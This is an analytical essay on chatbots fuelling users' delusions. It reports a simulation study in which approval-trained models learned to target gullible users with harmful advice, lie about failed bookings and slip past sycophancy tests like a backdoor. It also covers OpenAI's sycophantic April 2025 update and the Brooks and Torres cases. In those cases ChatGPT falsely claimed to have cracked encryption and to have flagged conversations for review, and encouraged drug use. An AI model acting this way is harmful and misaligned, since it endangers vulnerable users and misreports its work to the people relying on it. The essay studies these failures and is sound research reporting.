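The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated the first model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on this feedback, tried it on new simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

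In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The conversations were of four kinds.

| Conversation | What the users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for the habit | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that keeps failing | Not hearing about errors | Claim that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
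| Advice on whether to try something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with their own politics | Agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model did little of this, except that it gave some bad advice about risks and often agreed with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

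In the booking conversations, the model misleads all users alike. None of them can see that the tool has failed, so a false confirmation pleases them all, and training on their approval doesn't reward the model for treating them differently. Users of a therapy chatbot are more varied. Many people who are trying to stop gambling would rather hear a hard truth than be told to carry on, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population of users.

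### When only 2 per cent of users reward bad advice

The researchers call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win positive feedback from them by harmful means. They made gameable users differ from the others in two ways, one of which was how they rated the chatbot. In the conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers told the model playing a gameable user to prefer a chatbot that approved of the spending, and told the model playing any other user to prefer one that advised against it.

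The other difference was in the background text. Each conversation opened with notes that the chatbot had supposedly compiled in earlier sessions, covering the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote these notes, with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The chatbot received the notes but no label identifying gameable users, so it could learn the connection between the notes and gameability only from which of its replies earned good ratings.

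Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model trained on user approval learned to single them out. It encouraged their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of other users. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the gameable share shrank.

A calculation with invented ratings shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

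| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 2% who are gameable | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging every user gets by far the lowest average rating here, so training on these ratings would not produce uniform sycophancy. The highest-rated policy is to encourage gameable users and be honest with the rest. It beats honesty with everyone by only 0.12 points on average, but training works on individual replies, and encouraging a gameable user gets six points more than honesty does.

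Users in the training data differed in their problems and wording as well as their character, so the overall rates alone can't show that the model was reacting to gullibility. Williams and colleagues therefore also compared near-identical cases. One trained model advised against methamphetamine when a user who had never tried it asked whether to use it. The researchers then added two lines of notes saying that the user depended heavily on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth. Given the same question, the model recommended the drug and dismissed its risks as myths. This matched comparison shows targeting by the definition used here, although the harm lies in the advice as much as in any false belief.

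### Which cues the model could use

Notes that almost explicitly describe the user as gullible are an unusually obvious cue. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues replaced them with other cues. In this version, half of all users were gameable.

| What set gameable users apart | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
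| Faint hints in the message, with no notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing at the start, only the user's later replies | It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |
| Favourite colour in the notes, red for gameable users and blue for the rest | It learned faster than when the notes implied gullibility |

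The colour test is the most informative because context amplification can't easily explain its result. A user's message about smoking doesn't become stranger or more insistent because the notes mention a red armband. The model had learned that red predicted approval for harmful replies, and it needed no concept of vulnerability to do so. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit sign of gullibility may even slow this learning at first, because the original model tends to be more careful with a user described that way.

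The tests with faint hints are less clear-cut. In these tests, gameable users wrote messages that leaned further towards the bad decision or asked more openly for permission, so a model that agreed with whatever each user seemed to want would also have treated the two groups differently.

The half-and-half mix also makes the task easier. With the invented ratings above, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among the rest is enough. If 2 per cent are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them. Explicit character notes could plausibly be that reliable, but a needy tone or a late-night message probably could not, at least on its own. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour under uncertainty would depend on how common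 gameable users are, but they report results for the subtler cues only with the 50 per cent mix.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user offers a right or wrong guess with a phrase such as "I think the answer is". The second measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. They also tested the models for toxic language.

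Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored much the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest a gullible patient, so it never triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden fault that causes bad behaviour only in response to a particular trigger, although nobody planted this one. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model does not target susceptible users.

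To prevent the problem, the researchers mixed in conversations from standard safety datasets, up to 75 per cent of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

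Some of the trained models also wrote out their reasoning before replying. One, advising a man three days off methamphetamine, wrote a plan to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Most of the reasoning justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

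### How far the result reaches

The most serious limitation is that no real people took part. The gameable users were language models instructed to reward bad advice, so the experiment could not test whether susceptible people actually reward it. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of such people, and that some people do rate flattery highly or judge a reply before its consequences are clear. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

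The therapy conversations consisted of one message and one reply, whereas a delusional spiral can last for weeks. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than the short versions. The simulated users also wanted permission to drink, steal or overspend. None was forming a theory of physics or a belief about secret messages, and the simulation did not track their beliefs.

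Model size seems to matter less. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Williams and colleagues describe this as a check on whether harm emerges, not on whether a larger model can find a 2 per cent minority. A more capable model might recognise subtler cues, but it might also retain its safety training better.

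No one seems to have published a direct replication, successful or failed, in 2025 or 2026. Later papers cite the result without repeating the experiment. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists it among studies showing that training on feedback can induce manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), on detecting manipulation of vulnerable users, also has it in its references. The claim about a 2 per cent minority therefore still rests on one research group's simulations.

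The closest evidence from real people that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human approval made a model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the idea that training on approval can reward misleading replies, but not that a model will learn to mislead only certain users.

### The April 2025 update

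The model behind ChatGPT learned from users' ratings, and not only in the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew after a few days in April 2025. In its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models to behave. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the April update and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

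Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

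The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that changes in how it used feedback, memory and newer data might each have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examining HH found a single cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. If so, training on user approval was the main cause of the worst version.

What followed looks much more like uniform sycophancy than the laboratory result. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user, who was mocking the chatbot and showed no sign of being easily led, asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. If HH had flattered only a susceptible 2 per cent, most of the people complaining would have had nothing to complain about. HH could still have misled some users more than others on top of its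 general flattery, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version with GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman had publicly described the last couple of updates that way. When Brooks asked about pi in May, the default chatbot was therefore one that OpenAI itself considered too flattering.

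In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. By OpenAI's dates, the April update and the wider version of cross-chat memory both came later, so neither can explain those conversations. OpenAI was not yet searching users' conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no good measure of how many people were affected.

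### What OpenAI says it optimises

Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told The New York Times in August 2025 that the company optimises ChatGPT for retention, not engagement. According to the article, carried by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, she meant that OpenAI wants people to return regularly but not to use the chatbot for hours on end. OpenAI made a similar claim that week in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get what they came for, and that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

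A chatbot optimized for long sessions might end each reply with a cliffhanger, while one optimized for return visits might answer the question and stop. But if success is measured by return visits, a user who comes back every morning to work on a delusion counts as a success, just like one who finds ChatGPT helpful. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks the company had foreseen.

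According to the account of April 2025, OpenAI compared return rates when choosing among finished versions of the model. This can favour a version that flatters people, but choosing from a handful of candidates gives a model little opportunity to learn fine distinctions between users. Ratings used as a reward during training give it more opportunity, because they act on individual replies, as in the laboratory. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way, but has not said that it did the same with return visits.

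OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback, without giving details, but the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

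### What would have to hold in a deployed chatbot

The laboratory result would carry over only if susceptible users rated misleading replies differently from other people, the model's input contained cues that identified those users, and training on the ratings was strong enough to teach the model the connection between the cues and the ratings.

Some evidence suggests that approval varies between users. The people who tried HH before its release liked it, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it within hours. When GPT-5 arrived, some people felt they had lost a friend. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15 per cent of the population, were among those most vulnerable to constant validation. That is well above the 2 per cent in the experiment. But people who like warmth don't necessarily prefer falsehoods, and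 OpenAI has not published ratings broken down by type of user.

Whether training favours selective behaviour also depends on how the groups' preferences differ. In the experiment, the two groups wanted opposite things. But if nearly everyone likes flattery and susceptible users just like it more, a chatbot can earn good ratings by flattering everyone. Training would then favour selective behaviour only if stronger flattery or a bolder false claim pleased susceptible users but put the others off. A chatbot's claim to have found a demonic sigil in a receipt might well do that, but no one has measured whether it does.

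ChatGPT receives cues about its users from the conversation itself and from cross-chat memory, which is on by default and can supply the sort of background that the experiment's notes contained. It is unclear whether these cues were also available in training. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. The same would apply to ChatGPT if the system that turned users' ratings into rewards scored each reply without the conversation or memories behind it. OpenAI lists memory among the changes in the April update but does not explain whether remembered details were part of the training data. It is also not known whether real cues are reliable enough to identify a small minority of susceptible users.

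OpenAI had plenty of data on user approval. It asked ChatGPT users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to these choices. Each choice came from a particular user, so any difference in taste between susceptible users and others would have been in the data.

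*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few malicious users could spread false information through a model's answers just by rating its replies, but the false information reached all users, not a selected group.

In the laboratory, though, the model was usually rewarded only for user approval. OpenAI combines approval with other reward signals, and has not disclosed their relative weights or how many rounds of training GPT-4o went through. A strong penalty for false statements could have prevented selective misleading, or limited it to subjects where the penalty rarely applied. The safety data used in the experiment did not prevent it, but a large company can build much more sophisticated safeguards.

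OpenAI later trained its models to be more careful with distressed users, and continued this work with an update in October 2025. The training relies on signs in the text that a particular user is at risk, the same kind of cue a model would use to target susceptible users. If the training works, current models should be more careful with users who seem vulnerable, regardless of how GPT-4o treated them in the spring of 2025.

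## What do the two best documented conversations show?

In May 2025 Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, neither of whom had a history of mental illness, came to believe extraordinary things in conversations with GPT-4o. Brooks gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman published an analysis of it in August 2025, which DT Next reprinted. They read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to summarise the logs day by day, and wrote code to check the totals. (The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as it disclosed.)

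Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, in over 5,000 exchanges. More than 50 times he asked for a reality check, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Brooks later sued OpenAI, and the suit became part of a coordinated proceeding in California in February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces some of the messages with their dates and times. Brooks's lawyers chose messages that help his case, so the filing is better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than of why it wrote it. Much less of Torres's conversation has been published. The public record is mainly excerpts in a June 2025 Times article and other outlets' summaries of that article.

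### How Brooks's conversation changed

On the afternoon of 6 May, Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. It correctly explained pi as the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it. The discussion moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current methods for modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

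Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, considers this the turning point. She said ChatGPT's tone had been "pretty straightforward and accurate" until then and became flattering afterwards.

ChatGPT had little reason at that moment to treat Brooks as susceptible. The conversation contained a layman's questions and one sceptical remark. In earlier chats he had asked for recipes, vented about his divorce and sought life advice. But the free version he was using did not yet have the wider cross-chat memory, so ChatGPT had at most a few saved facts about him. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that ChatGPT remembered his interests and used them to manipulate him. In the published excerpts, however, the flattery starts before Brooks mentions lost sleep, missed meals or his state of mind. This fits general flattery better than the targeting of a vulnerable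 man, although a saved note about the divorce could have been a cue.

Within eight hours of the question about pi, ChatGPT had called Brooks's vague idea about time and numbers "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not graduated from high school, asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. From then on, the conversation contained a cue about his mental state, because Brooks himself had raised the possibility of delusion.

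On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, because his friends had joked that he would get rich and have a British butler by that name. That week he also reached the limits of the free version. ChatGPT told him that upgrading would let them collaborate "almost like lab partners", and he subscribed for $20 a month. It called his framework "chronoarithmics" and said it could help with problems in logistics, astronomy and quantum physics. It also ran what it described as a successful attempt to break standard encryption.

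At 2.56 am on 13 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in some kind of role play. It said no, told him he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys, and cited his frustrations and late-night test runs as proof that the work was real.

If Brooks could break encryption, the world's payments and private messages were in danger, and he had a duty to warn people. He sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency and other bodies, and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others' silence showed how serious the findings were, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

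On 19 May Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT acknowledged that he had been "deep in this for days, barely sleeping", and that this could look like a spiral to someone who hadn't followed the work. It then told him he was neither manic nor delusional. ChatGPT had restated the warning signs in its own words, so it had clearly processed them, but they did not make its answer more careful. It is impossible to tell whether they made the answer worse without seeing how ChatGPT would have answered someone who had the same theory but was sleeping well.

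Brooks asked once more whether it had all been a hallucination, and ChatGPT insisted that the work was sound. So he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument that it had reinforced a false narrative. It suggested professional help and gave him a suicide hotline only after he wrote that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse."

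ChatGPT wrote about eleven words for every one of Brooks's, so it generated each new reply from text that was mostly its own. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to persist in this situation. Brooks's doubts were short interruptions in a very long document written on the assumption that the discovery was real.

### Flattery and false reports of work

ChatGPT flattered Brooks by calling his remark insightful, but it also made false reports about its own work, such as telling him that a simulation had broken an encryption key. The false reports probably did more than the flattery to keep him convinced, because he had asked for proof when praise didn't fully convince him.

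According to the Times, ChatGPT began by writing real computer programs to try to break the encryption. When these made little progress, it falsely reported success. It also claimed that it could work on its own while Brooks slept, which it could not do. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". He also saw the precise mathematical meanings of words confused with looser ones. Brooks lacked the expertise to notice either problem, and the long, neatly numbered answers looked rigorous.

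The cheating Tao describes doesn't require a susceptible user. A professional programmer could get the same false report, but would be more likely to run the program and discover that the report was false. The model in Williams and colleagues' booking conversations likewise learned to claim success to users in general. A chatbot that makes false reports to everyone would do the most harm to people who can't check them.

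The case of Brooks's best friend, whom the Times calls Louis, is a small piece of evidence on this point. Brooks sent him screenshots and a picture of a force-field vest that ChatGPT had generated, and Louis and other friends were drawn into the belief. ChatGPT wasn't talking to Louis and could hardly have adapted its claims to his weaknesses. But a friend of 20 years was vouching for the claims, so the chatbot's text wasn't the only thing that persuaded him.

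The warning about surveillance is a different kind of falsehood because it frightened Brooks and was neither praise nor a claim about ChatGPT's work. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the researchers behind the chat-log studies, speculated that chatbots may have learned such plot turns from thrillers, science fiction and film scripts. He also thought the cliffhangers could come from training for engagement. The idea that chatbots learned from fiction fits context amplification well. Once the conversation contained a secret discovery and government agencies that did not answer, surveillance was an obvious next step in the plot. The warning also followed Brooks's own question about whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, so the chatbot was developing a fear he had already voiced.

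### Steven Adler and the reports that never reached OpenAI

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in January 2025 after four years, studied the whole transcript and published an analysis in October. Nolan (2025) interviewed him for the Fortune article *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Adler's most striking finding concerns what happened after Brooks stopped believing in the discovery.

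Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and later claimed to have submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. When Brooks asked for proof, it replied that his distressed language had automatically set off one alert and that it had triggered another manually.

None of this was true. ChatGPT can't start a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations to OpenAI, according to Adler (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*). Adler told Nolan the claims were so convincing that he began to doubt his own knowledge and asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

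By this stage ChatGPT had dropped the mathematics, but it was still claiming to have completed tasks it hadn't done. It had given Brooks successful simulations when he wanted proof of a theory, and it gave him incident reports now that he wanted an investigation. Its falsehoods changed to fit his request, and they continued after he had lost the delusion that might have marked him as an easy target. But he was obviously distressed, so these messages can't show what ChatGPT would have told a calm customer with a complaint. They do show that its claims were plausible enough to make an expert hesitate.

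Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that automatically label text) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks. The signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", so it led to no action. Brooks also sent OpenAI's human support staff descriptions of the harm and excerpts from the chat. Adler found that their replies were largely generic or irrelevant, and included advice on personalisation settings. According to the Times, one agent eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress.

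Classifier results from Brooks's transcript confirm that ChatGPT validated him heavily. To show that it validated him more than other people, someone would have to run the same classifier on conversations with users who brought equally weak theories but seemed less vulnerable. OpenAI is in the best position to do this because it has the classifiers and the conversations.

### Other chatbots continue the conversation

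To find out whether other chatbots would have gone along with Brooks, the Times gave parts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The journalists used the companies' programming interfaces to reconstruct the dialogue and have each model write the next reply. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages by Brooks and ChatGPT, followed by a new message from Brooks.

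Claude and Gemini answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever they entered the conversation. In one message, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. All three models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

Gemini had answered very differently when Brooks consulted it himself. The Times attributes the difference to Brooks giving Gemini the whole fantastic scenario in his first message, whereas the excerpts showed two parties building the story piece by piece. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, also said that chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd.

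The model swap is the strongest evidence for context amplification in the Brooks case. Models from two other companies, with no history of flattering him, produced the same kind of reply once their input contained the story and ChatGPT's enthusiastic replies to it. A quirk of OpenAI's training therefore can't be the whole explanation. A few pages from the transcript were enough to produce the effect, without weeks of conversation.

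Sycophancy shared by all three models could also explain why they agreed with Brooks in the excerpts. It explains Gemini's first answer less well, because a model that praised every theory should have praised this one when Brooks first described it. He may have sounded doubtful, and a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with his doubt, but Brooks had expressed doubts to ChatGPT more than 50 times and received reassurance. Greater frankness doesn't seem to explain Gemini's answer either, since the newspaper's test found it just as agreeable as ChatGPT when it was given the earlier conversation to continue. The conversation history seems to have made much of the difference.

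The results compared in this reasoning came from two quite different situations. Brooks used Gemini through his employer's premium access, while the Times tested 2.5 Flash through the programming interface, and his wording differed from the excerpts. The newspaper reports no run in which 2.5 Flash received the whole story in a first message. It also describes one set of replies and doesn't say how many runs it made, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

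The swap also tested only single replies in a conversation that ChatGPT had already shaped. Claude or Gemini might never have reached the same point if Brooks had asked one of them about pi on 6 May. Ordinary sycophancy explains the first flattering reply better than context amplification does, because the text before it was an accurate mathematics lesson, and a model that merely continued that text would have kept teaching. Context amplification does explain why so many later replies continued the story even when Brooks questioned it.

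The test can't exclude targeting, because the excerpts included Brooks's personal cues along with his theory. If Claude and Gemini also tend to mislead people who seem obsessed or exhausted, the result would look the same. The models responded to at least one of these cues, since they advised him to eat, but the test doesn't show whether they would have confirmed the breakthroughs less readily without them.

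| | Story built up over several messages | Whole story in the first message |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions obsession and missed meals | Claude and Gemini confirmed the breakthroughs | No result |
| User mentions neither | No result | Gemini rejected the story, assuming Brooks left such remarks out |

To get the two results missing from a matched comparison, the tester could delete the remarks about obsession and food from the excerpts, leave the theory and ChatGPT's replies unchanged, and count how often each model still confirmed the discovery. GPT-4o would be the obvious model to test, but OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*.

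Training can also make a model less likely to go along with such conversations. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test at the City University of New York and King's College London, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions while a newer ChatGPT model and Claude held back. The content of a conversation influences how a model responds, but the extent of that influence depends on the model.

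### Was Brooks ill?

The Times showed hundreds of pages of the chat to Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who runs Stanford's Lab for Mental Health Innovation. She saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", including the long hours without enough food or sleep and the grandiose belief that his inventions would change the world. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis.

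Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, saying he had smoked it for decades without psychological trouble. Worried that he had an undiagnosed illness, he began seeing a therapist in July. The therapist reassured him that he was not mentally ill and told the Times that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

The two professionals had different evidence. Vasan judged written messages from May, when Brooks was losing sleep and believed in the discovery. The therapist could talk to Brooks in person, but only after the belief had collapsed. A manic episode in May could have passed by July, so the therapist's reassurance doesn't show that Vasan was wrong. Her reading is also open to doubt, because she couldn't see from a chat log how Brooks behaved away from the screen, and the chatbot was continually encouraging him to express himself in grandiose terms.

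Even if Vasan is right, Brooks may not have been vulnerable when he asked about pi. He used more cannabis as the conversation became more stressful and lost sleep to continue it, so these risks grew during the spiral and may partly have resulted from it. Vasan called the chatbot an accelerant that turned a "little spark" into a fire, and said that some people are more prone to delusion than others but no one is free from risk.

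If Vasan, a psychiatrist, could recognise possible mania from the messages alone, ChatGPT's input contained the same signs. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI tries to cut such conversations off or suggest that the user think differently about something, but Vasan found no sign of this in the pages she read. ChatGPT did not protect a man who seemed unwell, but it may simply have failed to respond to the signs, which would not be targeting.

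### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an artificial world under someone else's control. According to Abdullahi (2025), in *‘I Manipulated. I Lied’*, the chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. The Times passage quoted by Longreads describes the next week as a dangerous, delusional spiral. (Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* describes it as lasting months, but the Times's own wording is the better guide.)

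Torres asked how to unplug his mind from the false reality, and told ChatGPT about his routines and the drugs he was taking. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic), and have minimal contact with other people. He followed the advice. He also asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it strongly enough, and ChatGPT told him he could.

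The chatbot clearly used personal information here, since it couldn't have told Torres to give up a particular medicine if he hadn't mentioned taking it. But the details may only have been material for the story. Torres had asked for a way out of a simulation and listed his drugs, and in a story about escaping reality he would naturally give up the ones that calmed him and keep the one that made the world feel unreal. It would count as targeting if his taking anxiety medication had made ChatGPT more likely to agree that the universe was false, but the published excerpts contain no comparison that could show this.

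Other people could get similar answers without Torres's history. Vie McCoy of Morpheus Systems, an AI research firm, tested dozens of models with prompts that suggested delusional or mystical thinking, and found that GPT-4o affirmed them in 68 per cent of cases, according to Abdullahi. Her test can't show that GPT-4o treated all users alike, because every prompt suggested such thinking and there was no ordinary user for comparison.

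According to Tom's Hardware, Torres also says that a message advising him to seek mental help appeared less than a week into the episode and was quickly deleted. ChatGPT dismissed it as outside interference. If his memory is right, even a safety warning became part of the delusion.

Torres eventually became suspicious and told ChatGPT to stop "gassing me up" and tell him the truth. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* takes its title from the reply, in which ChatGPT claimed to have lied to and manipulated him and 12 other people. It said that none of the others had fully survived and that Torres was the first to demand reform. It then said it was undergoing a "moral reformation".

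### What a chatbot's confession is worth

This is very weak evidence of targeting, although it looks direct and includes a plan and a number of victims. The first problem is the number. ChatGPT has no access to other people's conversations, so it can't count whom it has manipulated. The 12 victims must therefore be a continuation of the story, like the Breakers. The false incident reports in Brooks's transcript show that ChatGPT could describe access it didn't have just as confidently.

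ChatGPT was in no better position than an outside reader to explain why it had misled Torres. When it generated the confession, it had the earlier messages but no record of a motive behind them. Those messages were enough to establish that it had given him false answers. "I manipulated" also gives a reason for those answers, and the model could have generated that sentence whether or not the reason was true.

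Torres's demand also implied that ChatGPT was hiding something. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with such an accusation, and one that continues the existing plot would naturally write a scene in which the hero forces the system to reveal its purpose. Either habit would produce a confession without any earlier scheme. Jared Moore thought ChatGPT was "still being sycophantic", Raw Story reports. The confession flattered Torres by casting him as the first survivor and the person who could prevent more harm. He came away with a new delusion in place of the old one, believing that he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's morality.

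By Bayes' rule, a confession supports an accusation only if it is more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT confesses 90 per cent of the time when a user presses it hard, whether it targeted that user or treated them like everyone else. The confession then does not change the odds that it targeted the user.

Paul Heaton, an academic director at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, showed that a chatbot can accept a false accusation. The Intercept (2026) describes how he accused ChatGPT of hacking his email and sending texts to his contacts, which it could not do. He used the Reid technique, a confrontational style of police interrogation known for producing false confessions. ChatGPT kept correctly denying the charge, even when he tried bargaining. He then falsely claimed that a named OpenAI employee had told him about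 a flaw in the system, and drafted one confession after another until ChatGPT endorsed the wording.

In the final statement, ChatGPT accepted a finding that it attributed to an OpenAI investigation, but it did not claim to remember the deed. Heaton's experiment was a single informal test in which he had to work hard for the result, so it can't show how often chatbots confess falsely. It does show that a chatbot can confess to something it didn't do, following the interrogator's story. Torres seems to have needed far less pressure to get a confession.

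Brooks's transcript also contains a confession, but its tone is quite different. ChatGPT told him that it had seen logic and structure, that the exchange had become a feedback loop, and that it should have broken the loop. It didn't claim earlier victims or a plan to break anyone, as it had with Torres. The same underlying model produced both confessions, and each fit the conversation before it. ChatGPT had acted as Brooks's research partner and apologized as a colleague would, while Torres's conversation read like a thriller and the confession he got read like the villain's speech.

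In the complaint, Tech Justice Law Project argues that another of these messages indicates that both ChatGPT and OpenAI were aware of Brooks's situation. In that message, sent on 24 May, ChatGPT listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies. The list does suggest that these details were somewhere in the model's input, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read them, or that ChatGPT had used them earlier to decide how far to mislead him.

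A chatbot's denials deserve as much suspicion as its confessions. On 13 May ChatGPT told Brooks that it wasn't role-playing, and it later told him that the collaboration had been a fiction. The later statement was nearer the truth, but Brooks knew that from Gemini's answer and the lack of any working exploit. Investigators can check a confession by comparing its claims with independent messages and events. Torres's transcript contains the advice to take more ketamine, which confirms that part of the confession. The claim about 12 other victims has no such confirmation. To find out whether ChatGPT misled other people in the same way, researchers need those people's conversations.

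## What do larger collections of chat logs show?

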